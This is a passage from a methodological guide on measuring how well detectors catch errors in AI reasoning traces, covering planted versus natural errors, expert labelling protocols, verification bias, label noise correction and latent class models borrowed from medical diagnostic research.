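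Wu and colleagues trained three small models to notice and correct planted errors in four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. To check whether the planted errors were realistic, they took 100 traces per model with natural multiplication errors and generated 10,000 planted errors at the point where each trace went wrong. The planted errors included the exact natural error for 95% to 99% of the traces.

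The trained models still recognised far fewer natural errors than planted ones:

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

A plausible reason is that natural errors occur at steps where a model accepts a wrong answer as correct, and a similar model checking the work accepts it too. Errors planted at random places mostly miss these shared blind spots. If so, the danger is greatest when the detector is closely related to the model that writes the traces.

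The experiment is limited as evidence about test sets because the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and were learning to correct reasoning as they wrote it. Wu and colleagues also didn't measure coverage for Sudoku, which had the largest fall in the table, and appearing once in 10,000 attempts is a generous standard for coverage. The planted errors matched Qwen's natural multiplication errors in frequency much better than Gemma's, and Qwen's recognition fell less. With only two models to compare, this is weak evidence that frequency matters as well as coverage.

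Other results are more favourable. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector entirely on planted hallucinations in scientific peer reviews and ran it on 1,161 real reviews. The detector caught all 20 genuine cases, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity has a lower limit of about 83%. Its false-alarm rate was 22.1%, which means about 250 false alarms and a PPV of 7% if each case was in a different review.

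*Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) planted errors in successful runs by teams of AI agents, using 14 error types that earlier researchers had derived from more than 150 real failures. Training on these runs made models better at identifying the responsible agent and error on a separate, expert-annotated benchmark. But *Aegis* kept only runs in which the planted error made the task fail, so a test set built this way would contain no errors that the agents recovered from.

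These studies show that planted errors can be useful for training. A test set has a different job, which is to predict how detectors will perform on natural errors. Zheng, Wang and colleagues compiled scores for nine mathematical PRMs on both ProcessBench, whose errors are natural, and PRMBench. The two benchmarks rank the PRMs similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but some pairs swap places:

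| PRM | ProcessBench F1 (natural errors) | PRMBench score (planted errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.1 | 65.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 47.0 |

Skywork's PRM nearly ties for first place on planted errors but is 31 points behind the leader on natural ones. A team choosing between it and the PRM800K model would pick a different one depending on which benchmark it used. PRMBench's scoring and its broader definition of an error may explain part of this reversal, so we can't attribute all of it to planting.

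Planted errors can also be harder to catch than natural ones. The PRM trained on MedPRMBench caught 53% of the natural errors in ProcessBench but only 25% of the planted errors in PRMBench, while accepting at least 95% of correct material in both. It was weakest on redundancy, circular arguments and missing conditions. A team therefore can't treat a score on planted errors as an upper limit on what to expect in use.

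### Validating planted errors against a natural sample

Zheng, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked their planted errors against natural ones, and suggest a set of physician-labelled natural errors for the purpose. A team can do this for its own detector as follows:

1. **Collect natural cases.** Draw traces from the intended use and label them under the same definition of an error as the planted set. Keep the clean traces as well, because they are needed to check specificity.
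2. **Compare the mix.** Sort both sets of errors by type, severity and position. Then plant errors in the natural proportions, or reweight the results.
3. **Edit the controls too.** Have the model that plants the errors reword a correct step in each clean copy without changing its meaning, and check that the meaning survived. Both copies then carry signs of editing.
4. **Look for clues.** Train a word-frequency classifier to separate flawed steps from clean ones, and another to separate planted errors from natural ones. Ask reviewers who don't know the source to try the second task as well. Rerun the detector with the wrong question to see whether its verdicts change.
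5. **Run the fixed detector on both sets.** Compare sensitivity on planted and natural errors within each type, and specificity on edited and natural clean traces. Decide beforehand how large a difference would be acceptable.
6. **Repeat with several detectors** if the benchmark will be used to choose between them, and check that the order stays the same.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends similar comparisons with simple classifiers, as well as tuning a detector on one dataset and testing it on another. For planted errors, that means keeping the natural sample out of any tuning.

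Suppose the team will accept a difference of up to 10 percentage points between detection rates for planted and natural errors. If the detector catches 80 of 100 planted errors but only 60 of 100 natural ones, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 32 points, so the planted set can't replace natural cases. If it caught 80 of each, the interval would still run from about −11 to +11 points, and the team would need more cases before treating the two sets as interchangeable.

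A planted set that fails this check can still help catch faults during development, such as a new prompt that stops the detector from flagging arithmetic slips. Planted cases may also be the only way to test the detector on dangerous errors too rare to appear in the natural sample. In that case, the team should report sensitivity to these errors separately, by type, and leave the planted cases out of the overall estimate.

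## Build step-level labels that can serve as a reference standard

A detector's measured sensitivity and specificity are only as reliable as the labels used to calculate them. A pathologist can often determine whether a patient has cancer by examining tissue. Evaluators rarely have such a decisive test for errors in reasoning traces, so they rely on experts, answer keys, repeated sampling, other models or formal proof checkers.

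### What each source can establish

| Source of labels | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who read every step | Whether a step is right under a written definition, including gaps and misused theorems | Certainty, since experts miss errors and disagree about where they start |
| Final-answer check | Whether the answer matches the key | Whether the steps are sound, or where an error is |
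| Repeated sampling | How often a particular model reaches the right answer from a given step | Whether the step itself is right |
| Model annotators | A capable model's verdict on every step, at low cost | An independent standard for testing related models |
| Formal proof checker | That a formal version of the step is valid | That the prose matches the formal version, or that a step which fails the check is bad mathematics |

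An answer key is cheap and objective, but it can't reveal a wrong step behind a right answer. Zheng and colleagues found that such steps become much more common as problems get harder:

| ProcessBench problem set | Right answers with a wrong step | Flawed solutions that an answer key would find |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 200 of 207 (97%) |
| MATH | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | 500 of 594 (84%) |
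| OlympiadBench | 161 of 500 (32.2%) | 500 of 661 (76%) |
| Omni-MATH | 259 of 500 (51.8%) | 500 of 759 (66%) |

The pattern held for every model that wrote solutions, and none had a notably higher rate than the others. On Omni-MATH, a perfect detector graded against the answer key would appear to raise false alarms on more than half of the solutions that the key counts as correct.

The last column also overstates how well an answer key detects flawed solutions, because half of the solutions in ProcessBench have wrong answers. If a better model got 90% of its answers right, and one in ten of those right answers came from a solution with an error, the key would miss nearly half of the flawed solutions. Users most need a detector for these missed errors, since anyone with an answer key can already find the wrong answers. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, an answer key would have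 missed 24 of the 107 flawed traces.

Repeated sampling, the method behind Math-Shepherd, also depends on the answer key. Zhang and colleagues point out that it can mark a wrong step as right, because the model that completes the solution may recover from the error, or mark a right step as wrong, because the model may make a new mistake afterwards.

They also had a language model judge each step of the same 860,000 solutions. The sampled labels and the judge's labels agreed on where the error was in only about 40% of the solutions. The PRMs trained on each set of labels offer some indirect evidence about which was wrong. On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on the judge's labels had an average F1 of 46.5%, compared with 40.1% for the PRM trained on sampled labels and 56.5% for the one trained on human labels.

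Training on the judge's labels seems to have made the PRM lenient. On Omni-MATH it passed 95.4% of the error-free solutions but located only 22.3% of the first errors, compared with 29.8% for the PRM trained on human labels. The human labels covered different solutions, so the difference in labelling may not explain the whole gap.

### Formal proof checkers

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It makes almost no mistakes on the proofs it checks, but most reasoning traces are in ordinary prose. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write each step of a proof twice, once in prose and once in Lean. The model never saw Lean's output, so it couldn't repair its mistakes. They labelled every step before the first failure in Lean "correct", and the failing step and all later steps "incorrect".

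A formal step can fail even though the mathematics is sound, for example because the model applied a rewriting rule in the wrong direction. A second model therefore reads the error message and classifies the failure. To check the labels, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave a sample of proofs to Claude Opus 5 without the labels. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

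Most of the disagreement came from failures of the formal language. Depending on the type of failure, the judge considered 77% to 93% of these steps sound, and the team removed every proof whose first failure was of this kind. But the judge also considered 26 of 60 steps sound (43%, with a 95% interval of roughly 32% to 56%) in the two largest categories of *mathematical* error, which remain in the dataset. The judge comes from the same family as the models that wrote the proofs, so its verdicts are weak evidence about any single step. Still, a pass from Lean is clearly much more trustworthy than a failure.

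A pass also doesn't show by itself that the prose is correct, because Lean checks only the formal version. A model has to confirm that the prose makes the same argument.

The team also built a benchmark of 200 proofs with these labels, and four commercial models all mislabelled the same 26. Each model got between 72% and 80% of the proofs completely right, so if their mistakes were unrelated, we'd expect all four to fail together on about one proof at most. The 26 may be unusually hard, or some of their labels may be wrong, and we can't tell which from the shared failures alone. Experts could recheck these proofs, but they should also recheck a random sample of the others, because correcting labels only where the models disagree with them can raise the models' scores but never lower them.

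Labels from Lean also have their own target condition. They can count a true step as an error if it has too little justification, whereas ProcessBench does so only if the gap affects the solution's validity. This difference may partly explain why a verifier trained on Lean's labels beat one trained on PRM800K's human labels on four of five benchmarks but trailed it by 8 points on ProcessBench.

### How two benchmarks used experts

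Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise and required them to complete a tutorial and pass an exam. The annotators still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, which slowed them down and made their labels worse. The team therefore gave them reference solutions and answers, but told them to check every step anyway.

The team brought in a fourth and fifth expert only when the first three disagreed. The table shows how often the first three were enough:

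| Problem set | Erroneous solutions | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Experts find it harder to agree on an erroneous solution because they must also agree on which step contains the first error. Even allowing for that, agreement on hard problems is low. For 26.6% of the erroneous Omni-MATH solutions, two of the five experts disagreed with the final label.

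The percentages also leave out the solutions that the team discarded, mostly because no three experts agreed. If we include those, the first three experts agreed on roughly 46% of all the solutions they read. A detector that disagrees with a ProcessBench label on a hard problem may therefore match the judgement of a minority of the experts.

Reference solutions can also bias annotators. An annotator who can see that the final answer is wrong knows there must be an error and will keep looking until they find one. They have less reason to be suspicious when the answer is right. Three annotators with the same reference solution might also all reject a valid but unusual method. Their agreement would then come partly from the shared solution, and adding more annotators who had read it wouldn't remove the bias.

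Pandit and colleagues built the Hard2Verify labels through repeated review instead of independent votes. One annotator labelled each solution, and others reviewed the labels in three further rounds. Before the main labelling, the researchers labelled three solutions themselves, discussed them with the annotators and revised the instructions.

The final instructions are a good model for anyone writing their own. When a step uses a theorem, annotators have to check that its conditions hold and that the solution states and applies its conclusion correctly. When a step claims that a second case follows "by a similar argument", they have to confirm that it does. They are also reminded that the official solution may not be the only valid one.

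The work took more than 500 hours for 200 solutions, or about two and a half hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. The longest solution took up to four hours. Spending that long probably catches subtle errors that a quicker reading would miss. But reviewers who start from somebody else's labels are likely to accept some they wouldn't have chosen themselves, and a chain of reviews doesn't measure how often independent experts would agree. For the same money, a team could have two experts label each solution separately and bring in a third when they differ.

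### When labellers see a model's verdict

Medical researchers distinguish two ways a test can contaminate its own reference standard. *Review bias* arises when the people applying the reference standard know the test's result. A radiologist who knows that the first scan was positive may look harder at the second one. *Incorporation bias* arises when the test is part of the reference standard. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of a study of scans for detecting blocked brain shunts. The reference standard was the surgeons' decision to operate, which they made after looking at the scans.

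Both problems arise when people check labels drafted by a model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 annotators assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations, some with suggestions from a language model. Annotators who saw the suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the model's labels. The model scored significantly higher against their labels than against labels from people who had worked alone.

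Expertise doesn't remove the effect. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' labels matched a model's 43.9% of the time when the experts worked without its suggestions and 71.5% of the time when they saw them. Both studies used tasks with a lot of room for interpretation, so the effect is probably smaller for arithmetic slips, but deciding whether a proof has enough justification also takes judgment.

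Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AudioProcessBench*, let models influence both the labels and how carefully people checked them. The benchmark contains 3,872 traces in which models reason about audio clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus each labelled every step, and their agreement determined what happened next:

- If the two models agreed completely, the trace kept their labels. Two people reviewed a random sample of 200 such traces.
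- If they disagreed slightly, two people labelled the trace independently, and a third settled any disagreement.
- If they disagreed a lot, the team first discarded traces of poor quality and then followed the same procedure.

An error that both models missed would usually stay in the benchmark labelled "correct". Zhao and colleagues chose models from different families to reduce this risk. They report that the two people reviewing the sample agreed with each other on the position of errors more than 95% of the time, but it would be more useful to know how often people who hadn't seen the models' labels would have given the same ones.

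They then tested 11 critics on the benchmark, including Gemini-3-Flash and several Qwen models. Gemini-3-Flash scored highest, at 67.9, followed by Step-Audio-R1 at 63.2. Gemini-3-Flash may well be the best critic, but if it tends to miss the same errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro, the benchmark counts some of its misses as correct verdicts, and we can't tell how much of its lead comes from this. The study gives some reason to worry about shared misses, since most of the stronger reasoning models were worse at judging their own traces than other models' traces.

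Other teams use similar shortcuts. For *SearchAuditor* (2026), a language model proposed regions of long search traces that might contain an error, and a single annotator confirmed, corrected or discarded them. This saves a lot of reading, but the annotator is less likely to notice an error outside the proposed regions. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra Pro to draft its labels, which human reviewers confirmed unanimously. The paper sensibly describes this as confirmation rather than evidence of independent agreement.

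Contamination can also be harder to spot. Hard2Verify let annotators use language models as aids and later tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, among others, as critics. If an annotator asked one of these models about a difficult step, its answer may have influenced the label. An evaluator who allows such tools should at least record which ones the annotators used and on which steps.

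### When the detector decides what gets checked

*Verification bias* can arise even if every label is correct. Labelling is expensive, so a team tends to label the traces its detector flags and only a few of the others.

Suppose a detector reads 10,000 solutions, of which 200 are wrong. Its true sensitivity is 60% and its true specificity is 95%. The team checks every flagged solution and a random 5% of the rest:

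| | All solutions: wrong | All solutions: right | Checked: wrong | Checked: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 120 | 490 | 120 | 490 |
| **Not flagged** | 80 | 9,310 | 4 | 466 |

If the team calculates accuracy from the checked solutions alone, sensitivity appears to be 120/124, or 97%, and specificity 466/956, or 49%. Sensitivity is overestimated because the sample contains all the caught errors but only a twentieth of the missed ones. Specificity is underestimated because the sample contains all the false alarms but only a twentieth of the solutions that the detector was right not to flag.

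The remedy is to count each checked solution from the unflagged group 20 times. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of wrong and right solutions among the flagged ones, *c* and *d* are the same numbers in the sample of unflagged ones, and *f* is the fraction of unflagged solutions checked, then

Se = a / (a + c/f)

Sp = (d/f) / (b + d/f)

With *f* = 0.05, the four missed errors represent 80 and the 466 sound solutions represent about 9,310, so the estimates return to 60% and 95%.

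Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction of this kind for medical tests in 1983. Pavlou and colleagues describe its effect on a study of heart scans. Doctors are more likely to order the definitive test, an invasive X-ray of the arteries, if the scan looks abnormal. The correction lowered the scan's estimated sensitivity from 98% to 65% and raised its estimated specificity from 13% to 67%.

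The correction assumes that the team picks unflagged solutions at random. If reviewers instead pick ones that look suspicious, they might find ten missed errors. Multiplying by 20 would then give an estimate of 200 missed errors, and estimated sensitivity would fall to 37.5%. Reviewers can give priority to suspicious cases only if the team sorts solutions into groups beforehand, samples each group at random and records what fraction of each group it sampled.

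Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate of sensitivity still depends on the few missed errors the team finds. If the team found one instead of four, the estimate would be 86%, and with eight it would be 43%. Checking a larger share of the unflagged solutions with the most suspicious scores can make the estimate more precise. Suppose that 60 of the 80 missed errors are among the 1,000 most suspicious unflagged solutions. If the team checks 176 of those and 294 of the others, the total is still 470 checks, but the standard error of the estimated number of missed errors falls from about 39 to 29.

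A different problem, *differential verification*, arises when every solution gets a check but the unflagged ones get a weaker one. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010) analyse it for cancer screening in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*. People with a suspicious scan have a biopsy, while doctors assume the others are healthy unless follow-up reveals a cancer. In one trial they cite, the investigators found 81 of 335 cancers only because they had planned a longer follow-up than usual. Both screening tests and the usual year of follow-up had missed those 81.

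If the weaker check finds a share *e* of the errors that the detector missed, and makes no false accusations, then

apparent sensitivity = Se / [Se + e × (1 − Se)].

Suppose experts read all the flagged solutions in the example, and the team uses an answer key to label the rest. If the key reveals a quarter of the 80 errors the detector missed, the detector's apparent sensitivity is 86% instead of 60%. The other 60 missed errors count as sound solutions that the detector correctly passed, so apparent specificity also rises, but only slightly because errors are rare. Weighting can't correct this, because nobody knows which of the unflagged solutions are wrong. The team needs experts to read a random sample of the unflagged solutions.

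### Labellers miss rare errors

Labelling that random sample means finding a handful of errors among hundreds of sound solutions, which people do badly. When targets are rare, people say "no" more readily, so they miss a larger share of them and raise fewer false alarms. Researchers have seen this *prevalence effect* in radiology and airport baggage screening.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment, run on a medical labelling platform, that looked for ways to reduce the effect. The 290 participants judged whether images of white blood cells showed a blast, a kind of cancerous cell. Only 20% of the unlabelled images showed one. Participants got feedback on the third of the images that had known answers. Blasts appeared in 20% of these feedback images for some participants and 50% for others.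 Some participants gave yes-or-no answers, while others gave probabilities.

When blasts made up 20% of the feedback images, individuals missed 35% to 40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the other cells as blasts. Combining nine yes-or-no answers per image reduced the miss rate to 28%. Balanced feedback reduced it further but raised the false-alarm rate. Asking for probabilities also helped, because averaging them keeps information about uncertainty that a vote discards.

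With 20% feedback, the best results came from correcting the participants' probabilities afterwards. Epping and colleagues used the images with known answers to estimate how far the probabilities were from the truth, then adjusted the rest accordingly. Adjusting each person's answers and then the group average cut the miss rate to about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Adjusting only the individuals' answers backfired, and the group missed more than half of the blasts.

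They also reanalysed an earlier laboratory experiment in which some students saw only 10% blasts. Those students missed 51% of them, and a majority vote made the misses *more* common. If each of three labellers has an independent probability *p* of spotting an error, the probability that a majority spots it is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If each labeller's probability *p* of noticing an error is 0.8, the majority spots 90% of errors, but this falls to 35% when *p* is 0.4. Adding labellers therefore helps only if each is more likely than not to notice the error.

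Judging a cell image takes seconds, while an expert might spend an hour on a proof, so these percentages don't carry over. But the conditions in the verification example are much more extreme. If labellers read the unflagged solutions as a separate batch, under 1% of the solutions they read will contain an error. If they miss two of the four solutions with errors, the estimated weighted sensitivity rises from 60% to 75%. Mixing the unflagged solutions with the flagged ones raises the share with errors to 11% and also prevents labellers from guessing the detector's verdict from the batch.

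### A labelling protocol

1. Write down the target condition, with rules for gaps, repaired mistakes and steps that rest on an earlier error. Have two or three people label a few solutions, compare their reasons and revise the rules before the main work begins.
2. Choose the solutions at random, ideally without using the detector at all. If labels are too expensive for that, check a known fraction of the flagged solutions and a known fraction of the rest. Fix the random selection in advance and keep the fractions for weighting.
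3. Remove the detector's verdicts and the name of the model that wrote each solution. Shuffle flagged and unflagged solutions together.
4. Have at least two experts label every solution independently, and ask each for the location of the first error and the probability that there is one. If they need a reference solution, have them record a provisional verdict before they open it.
5. Mix in solutions with known labels, about half of them flawed, and give feedback on these. Use them to correct the experts' probabilities, and leave them out of the accuracy figures.
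6. Send disagreements to a third expert who doesn't know who gave which label. Keep all the original labels and report unresolved cases separately.
7. Use software for questions that it can settle, such as arithmetic or a formal proof. Don't let the detector, or any model from the same family, draft labels or advise the experts.
8. Have new experts recheck a random sample of the finished labels. *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark about the steps people take in videos, is a good example. Its team selected 756 of 3,014 steps before seeing any results of the audit, and three experts who hadn't worked on the original labels examined all 756.
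9. If different groups of experts label different solutions, give them some in common. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for an ear condition, two panels of three specialists divided the patients between them but both diagnosed the same 20, so the researchers could measure how well the panels agreed. They also withheld the results of the tests under evaluation, except for one already in routine use.
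10. Publish how many experts labelled each solution, their qualifications, what they could see, how they settled disagreements and how often they agreed. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, recommend what medical studies should report about their panels, and *The LEADING guideline* provides a formal reporting standard because existing ones, including STARD, don't cover panels fully.

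## Correct for labels that are themselves wrong

Even careful labelling leaves some mistakes. If a sound trace is labelled as flawed, a detector that correctly passes it is counted as missing an error. If a real error is left unlabelled, a detector that finds it is counted as raising a false alarm. A detector that makes the same mistake as the labels is counted as correct.

### What independent mistakes do to the scores

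Suppose a team runs a detector on 20,000 traces, 10% of which contain an error. The detector has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The labels have error rates too: they mark 90% of the flawed traces as flawed and 95% of the sound ones as sound. Suppose also that the two sets of mistakes are independent, so the detector is no more likely to slip on a trace that the labels got wrong than on any other trace of the same kind. The expected counts are:

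| Detector | Label | Traces | Really flawed | Really sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flawed | 1,755 | 1,710 | 45 |
| Flag | Sound | 1,045 | 190 | 855 |
| No flag | Flawed | 945 | 90 | 855 |
| No flag | Sound | 16,255 | 10 | 16,245 |

The detector flags 1,755 of the 2,700 traces labelled flawed, so its apparent sensitivity is 65%. Its apparent specificity is 16,255/17,300, or 94%. Apparent sensitivity is this low because a third of the traces labelled flawed are actually sound, and the detector correctly passes nearly all of those. Even a perfect detector would have an apparent sensitivity of only 67% on these labels.

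If *a* is the sensitivity of the labels and *b* their specificity, then

apparent Se = [πa × Se + (1 − π)(1 − b)(1 − Sp)] / [πa + (1 − π)(1 − b)]

apparent Sp = [(1 − π)b × Sp + π(1 − a)(1 − Se)] / [(1 − π)b + π(1 − a)]

With the same detector and labels, apparent sensitivity would be 29% at a base rate of 2% and 90% at a base rate of 50%. When errors are rare, label errors reduce apparent sensitivity mainly through correct solutions that are labelled as flawed. At the 10% base rate, raising the labels' specificity from 95% to 99% would raise apparent sensitivity from 65% to 87%, while raising their sensitivity from 90% to 100% would raise it only to 67%. On benchmarks where most solutions are flawed, the main effect is instead that errors the labels miss reduce apparent specificity.

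Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated this problem for radiology software, which researchers increasingly judge against labels that a language model extracts from written reports. At 10% prevalence they found an error in estimated sensitivity of up to 0.37, for a detector and labels with exactly the rates used above. The shortfall in the worked example is only 0.30. The two numbers differ because 0.37 is the distance between the best and worst possible cases, which depend on how the detector's mistakes overlap with those in the labels:

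| Overlap between the mistakes | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 63% | 93.6% |
| Independent | 65% | 94.0% |
| As much as possible | 100% | 99.4% |

Independence is close to the worst case here. (The study's abstract also says that a perfect detector would appear to have about 53% sensitivity if the labels had 95% specificity. That figure belongs to labels with 90% specificity, and the formula gives 69% for 95%.)

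### When the detector and the labels share mistakes

The last row of the table makes a 95% detector look almost perfect. Shared mistakes can also hide a much weaker one.

Suppose another 20,000 traces contain 2,000 errors. The labels mark no sound trace as wrong, but they miss the 500 subtlest errors. The detector catches 1,400 errors, so its true sensitivity is 70%. If its misses were independent of the labels' misses, its apparent sensitivity would also be 70%. But if it tends to miss the same subtle errors, perhaps because a related model drafted the labels, 1,380 of the errors it catches might be among the 1,500 that the labels mark. Its apparent sensitivity would then be 92%, and the other 20 errors it catches would count as false alarms.

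Noisy labels therefore don't always make a detector look worse, so a team that knows its labels contain mistakes can't assume that the detector's true accuracy is higher than its measured accuracy.

### Why rechecking only the disagreements favours the detector

Re-examining the traces where the detector and the labels disagree can uncover wrong labels. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research-level physics problems and compared their final answers with those of the experts who had supplied the problems. When the experts looked more closely at the problems that the best agent, which ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, seemed to have got wrong, they found subtle errors in several of their own solutions. The agent's answer was right in every such case, which brought its score to 49 out of 50. Each faulty solution left in the key would have lowered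 its score by 2 percentage points.

As a detector improves, label errors account for a larger share of its apparent mistakes. In the first example above, 855 of the 945 apparent misses are sound traces with the wrong label. A team that didn't recheck the labels would wrongly count those 855 against the detector.

Medical researchers call the practice of rechecking only disagreements *discrepant analysis*. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, explain that it raises the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. This happens because, as with the disputed Lean proofs, nobody rechecks the detector's apparent successes. Even if the team settled the 1,990 disagreements in the first example by tossing a coin, apparent sensitivity would rise from 65% to 83%.

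If the recheck of the disagreements is perfect, the only label mistakes left are those that the detector shares, and each one counts in its favour. In the first example, independent mistakes rarely coincide, so the estimate becomes 95.6%, close to the true 95%. In the second example, the estimate only moves from 92.0% to 92.1%, although the true value is 70%, because the 480 errors that both the detector and the labels missed count as agreements and nobody rechecks them.

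Chandra and colleagues describe rechecking only disagreements, but the bias is probably small in their study because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. An agent and an expert would seldom reach the same wrong number unless they had followed the same faulty source. A detector's verdict, however, is only yes or no, so it can easily match a wrong label.

The practice persists in medicine. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports further testing of 62 discrepant results, after which the new test's agreement with positive results "improved to 95.3%". *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* handles its discrepancies better, reporting what the extra tests found but leaving the original accuracy figures unchanged.

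### Rechecking without the bias

The remedy is to recheck some of the agreements as well. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for companies seeking US approval of a test, suggests using the reference standard on every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, then adjusting the estimates.

For a detector, the team sorts the traces into the four groups in the first table and draws a random sample from each. More careful experts recheck the samples without seeing the detector's verdict or the original label. The team then weights each sample to represent its whole group, as in the correction for verification bias, and calculates sensitivity and specificity.

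Hawkins and colleagues work through an invented study of 3,000 specimens, with 200 rechecked in each of four groups. The new test's apparent sensitivity is 90%, because it is positive for 1,800 of the 2,000 specimens that were positive on the old test. From the rechecks, they estimate 1,950 true positives and 90 false negatives, which gives a sensitivity of 95.6%, with a margin of about 1.4 points. They calculate that rechecking specimens without first sorting them into groups would have taken 1,450 rechecks, instead of 800, to reach the same precision.

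The same design can find errors that both the detector and the labels missed in the second example. The detector and the labels agree that 17,580 traces are sound. If the team rechecks 500 of these, it should find about 14 errors, which scales to about 492 in the whole group. Counting these as misses lowers the estimated sensitivity from 92% to about 70%, with an interval of roughly 62% to 80%.

Without that sample, sensitivity could be anything from 7%, if all 17,580 traces contained an error, to 92%, if none did. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* calculates the same kind of worst-case range for a model's accuracy when people have checked only some of its answers. Unlike a confidence interval, this range stays just as wide if the team adds more traces but leaves the same share unchecked.

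All this assumes that the recheck is correct. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews methods for evaluating medical tests without a perfect reference standard. It reports that discrepant analysis is generally not recommended, and calls for more research on whether rechecking a sample of the agreements removes enough of the bias. Some bias will remain if the second group of experts tends to miss the same things as the first.

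### Estimating accuracy without trusted labels

Sometimes there is no way to recheck the labels that is clearly better than the original labelling. In that case, a *latent class model* can help. It treats the truth as unobserved and infers it from how several fallible judges agree and disagree. The judges can be people, models or both, and the detector can be one of them.

The best-known version comes from Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979. For yes-or-no verdicts it works like this:

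1. Give each trace a provisional probability of containing an error, such as the share of judges who flagged it.
2. Use those probabilities as weights to estimate the base rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use Bayes' rule and these estimates to recalculate the probability for each trace.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The third step gives more weight to better judges. Suppose the base rate is 10%, judge A has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, judge B has 70% and 90%, and judge C has 60% and 80%. If only A flags a trace, the probability of an error is 25%. If only B and C flag it, the probability is 20%, even though they are the majority.

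Three judges are just enough to estimate the seven unknowns, which are the base rate and two accuracy rates for each judge. Three yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent quantities.

The method also needs many traces. In *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026), five language models rated news summaries. With all 1,600 summaries, the Dawid-Skene scores correlated at 0.555 with human ratings, compared with 0.521 for a simple average of the models' scores. With 50 summaries, the advantage nearly disappeared (0.529 compared with 0.526). The method might hold up better in a detector study, because yes-or-no verdicts require far fewer error rates per judge than the five-point scales used there.

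With two judges, there are five unknowns but only three observable quantities. Hui and Walter solved this problem in 1980 by using two populations with different base rates. The second population adds one unknown, its base rate, and three observable quantities, making six of each.

For example, the two judges could be the detector and the labels from the first example, applied to a set of easy problems and a set of hard ones. The team doesn't know either judge's accuracy and sees only these six figures:

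| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the trace | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| Label says it is flawed | 13.5% | 47.5% |
| Both | 8.775% | 42.875% |

The solution takes four steps:

1. **Compare the sets.** The flag rate differs by 36 points between the sets, which equals the detector's Youden's J (Se + Sp − 1) times the difference in base rates. The labels differ by 34 points, which equals their own J times the same difference.
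2. **Measure the excess agreement.** If flags and labels were unrelated, both would occur in 14.0% × 13.5% = 1.89% of the easy traces. The actual figure is 6.885 points higher. In the hard set, the excess is 19.125 points. Each excess equals the product of the two J values times π(1 − π).
3. **Find the base rates.** Dividing each excess by 0.36 × 0.34 cancels both J values. This leaves π₁(1 − π₁)/(π₂ − π₁)² = 0.5625 for the easy set and π₂(1 − π₂)/(π₂ − π₁)² = 1.5625 for the hard one. The solution is 10% and 50%. A mirror image, 90% and 50%, fits equally well, but only if both judges are worse than chance.
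4. **Find the accuracy rates.** The detector's J is 0.36/0.40 = 0.90. Real errors therefore account for 9 points more of the easy set's flags than they would if the detector were guessing, which leaves a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. The same calculation gives 90% and 95% for the labels.

The team has recovered everything without rechecking any traces. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, prove that the solution is unique if both judges do better than chance, the two populations have different base rates, each judge has the same error rates in both populations, and the judges' mistakes are independent given the true label.

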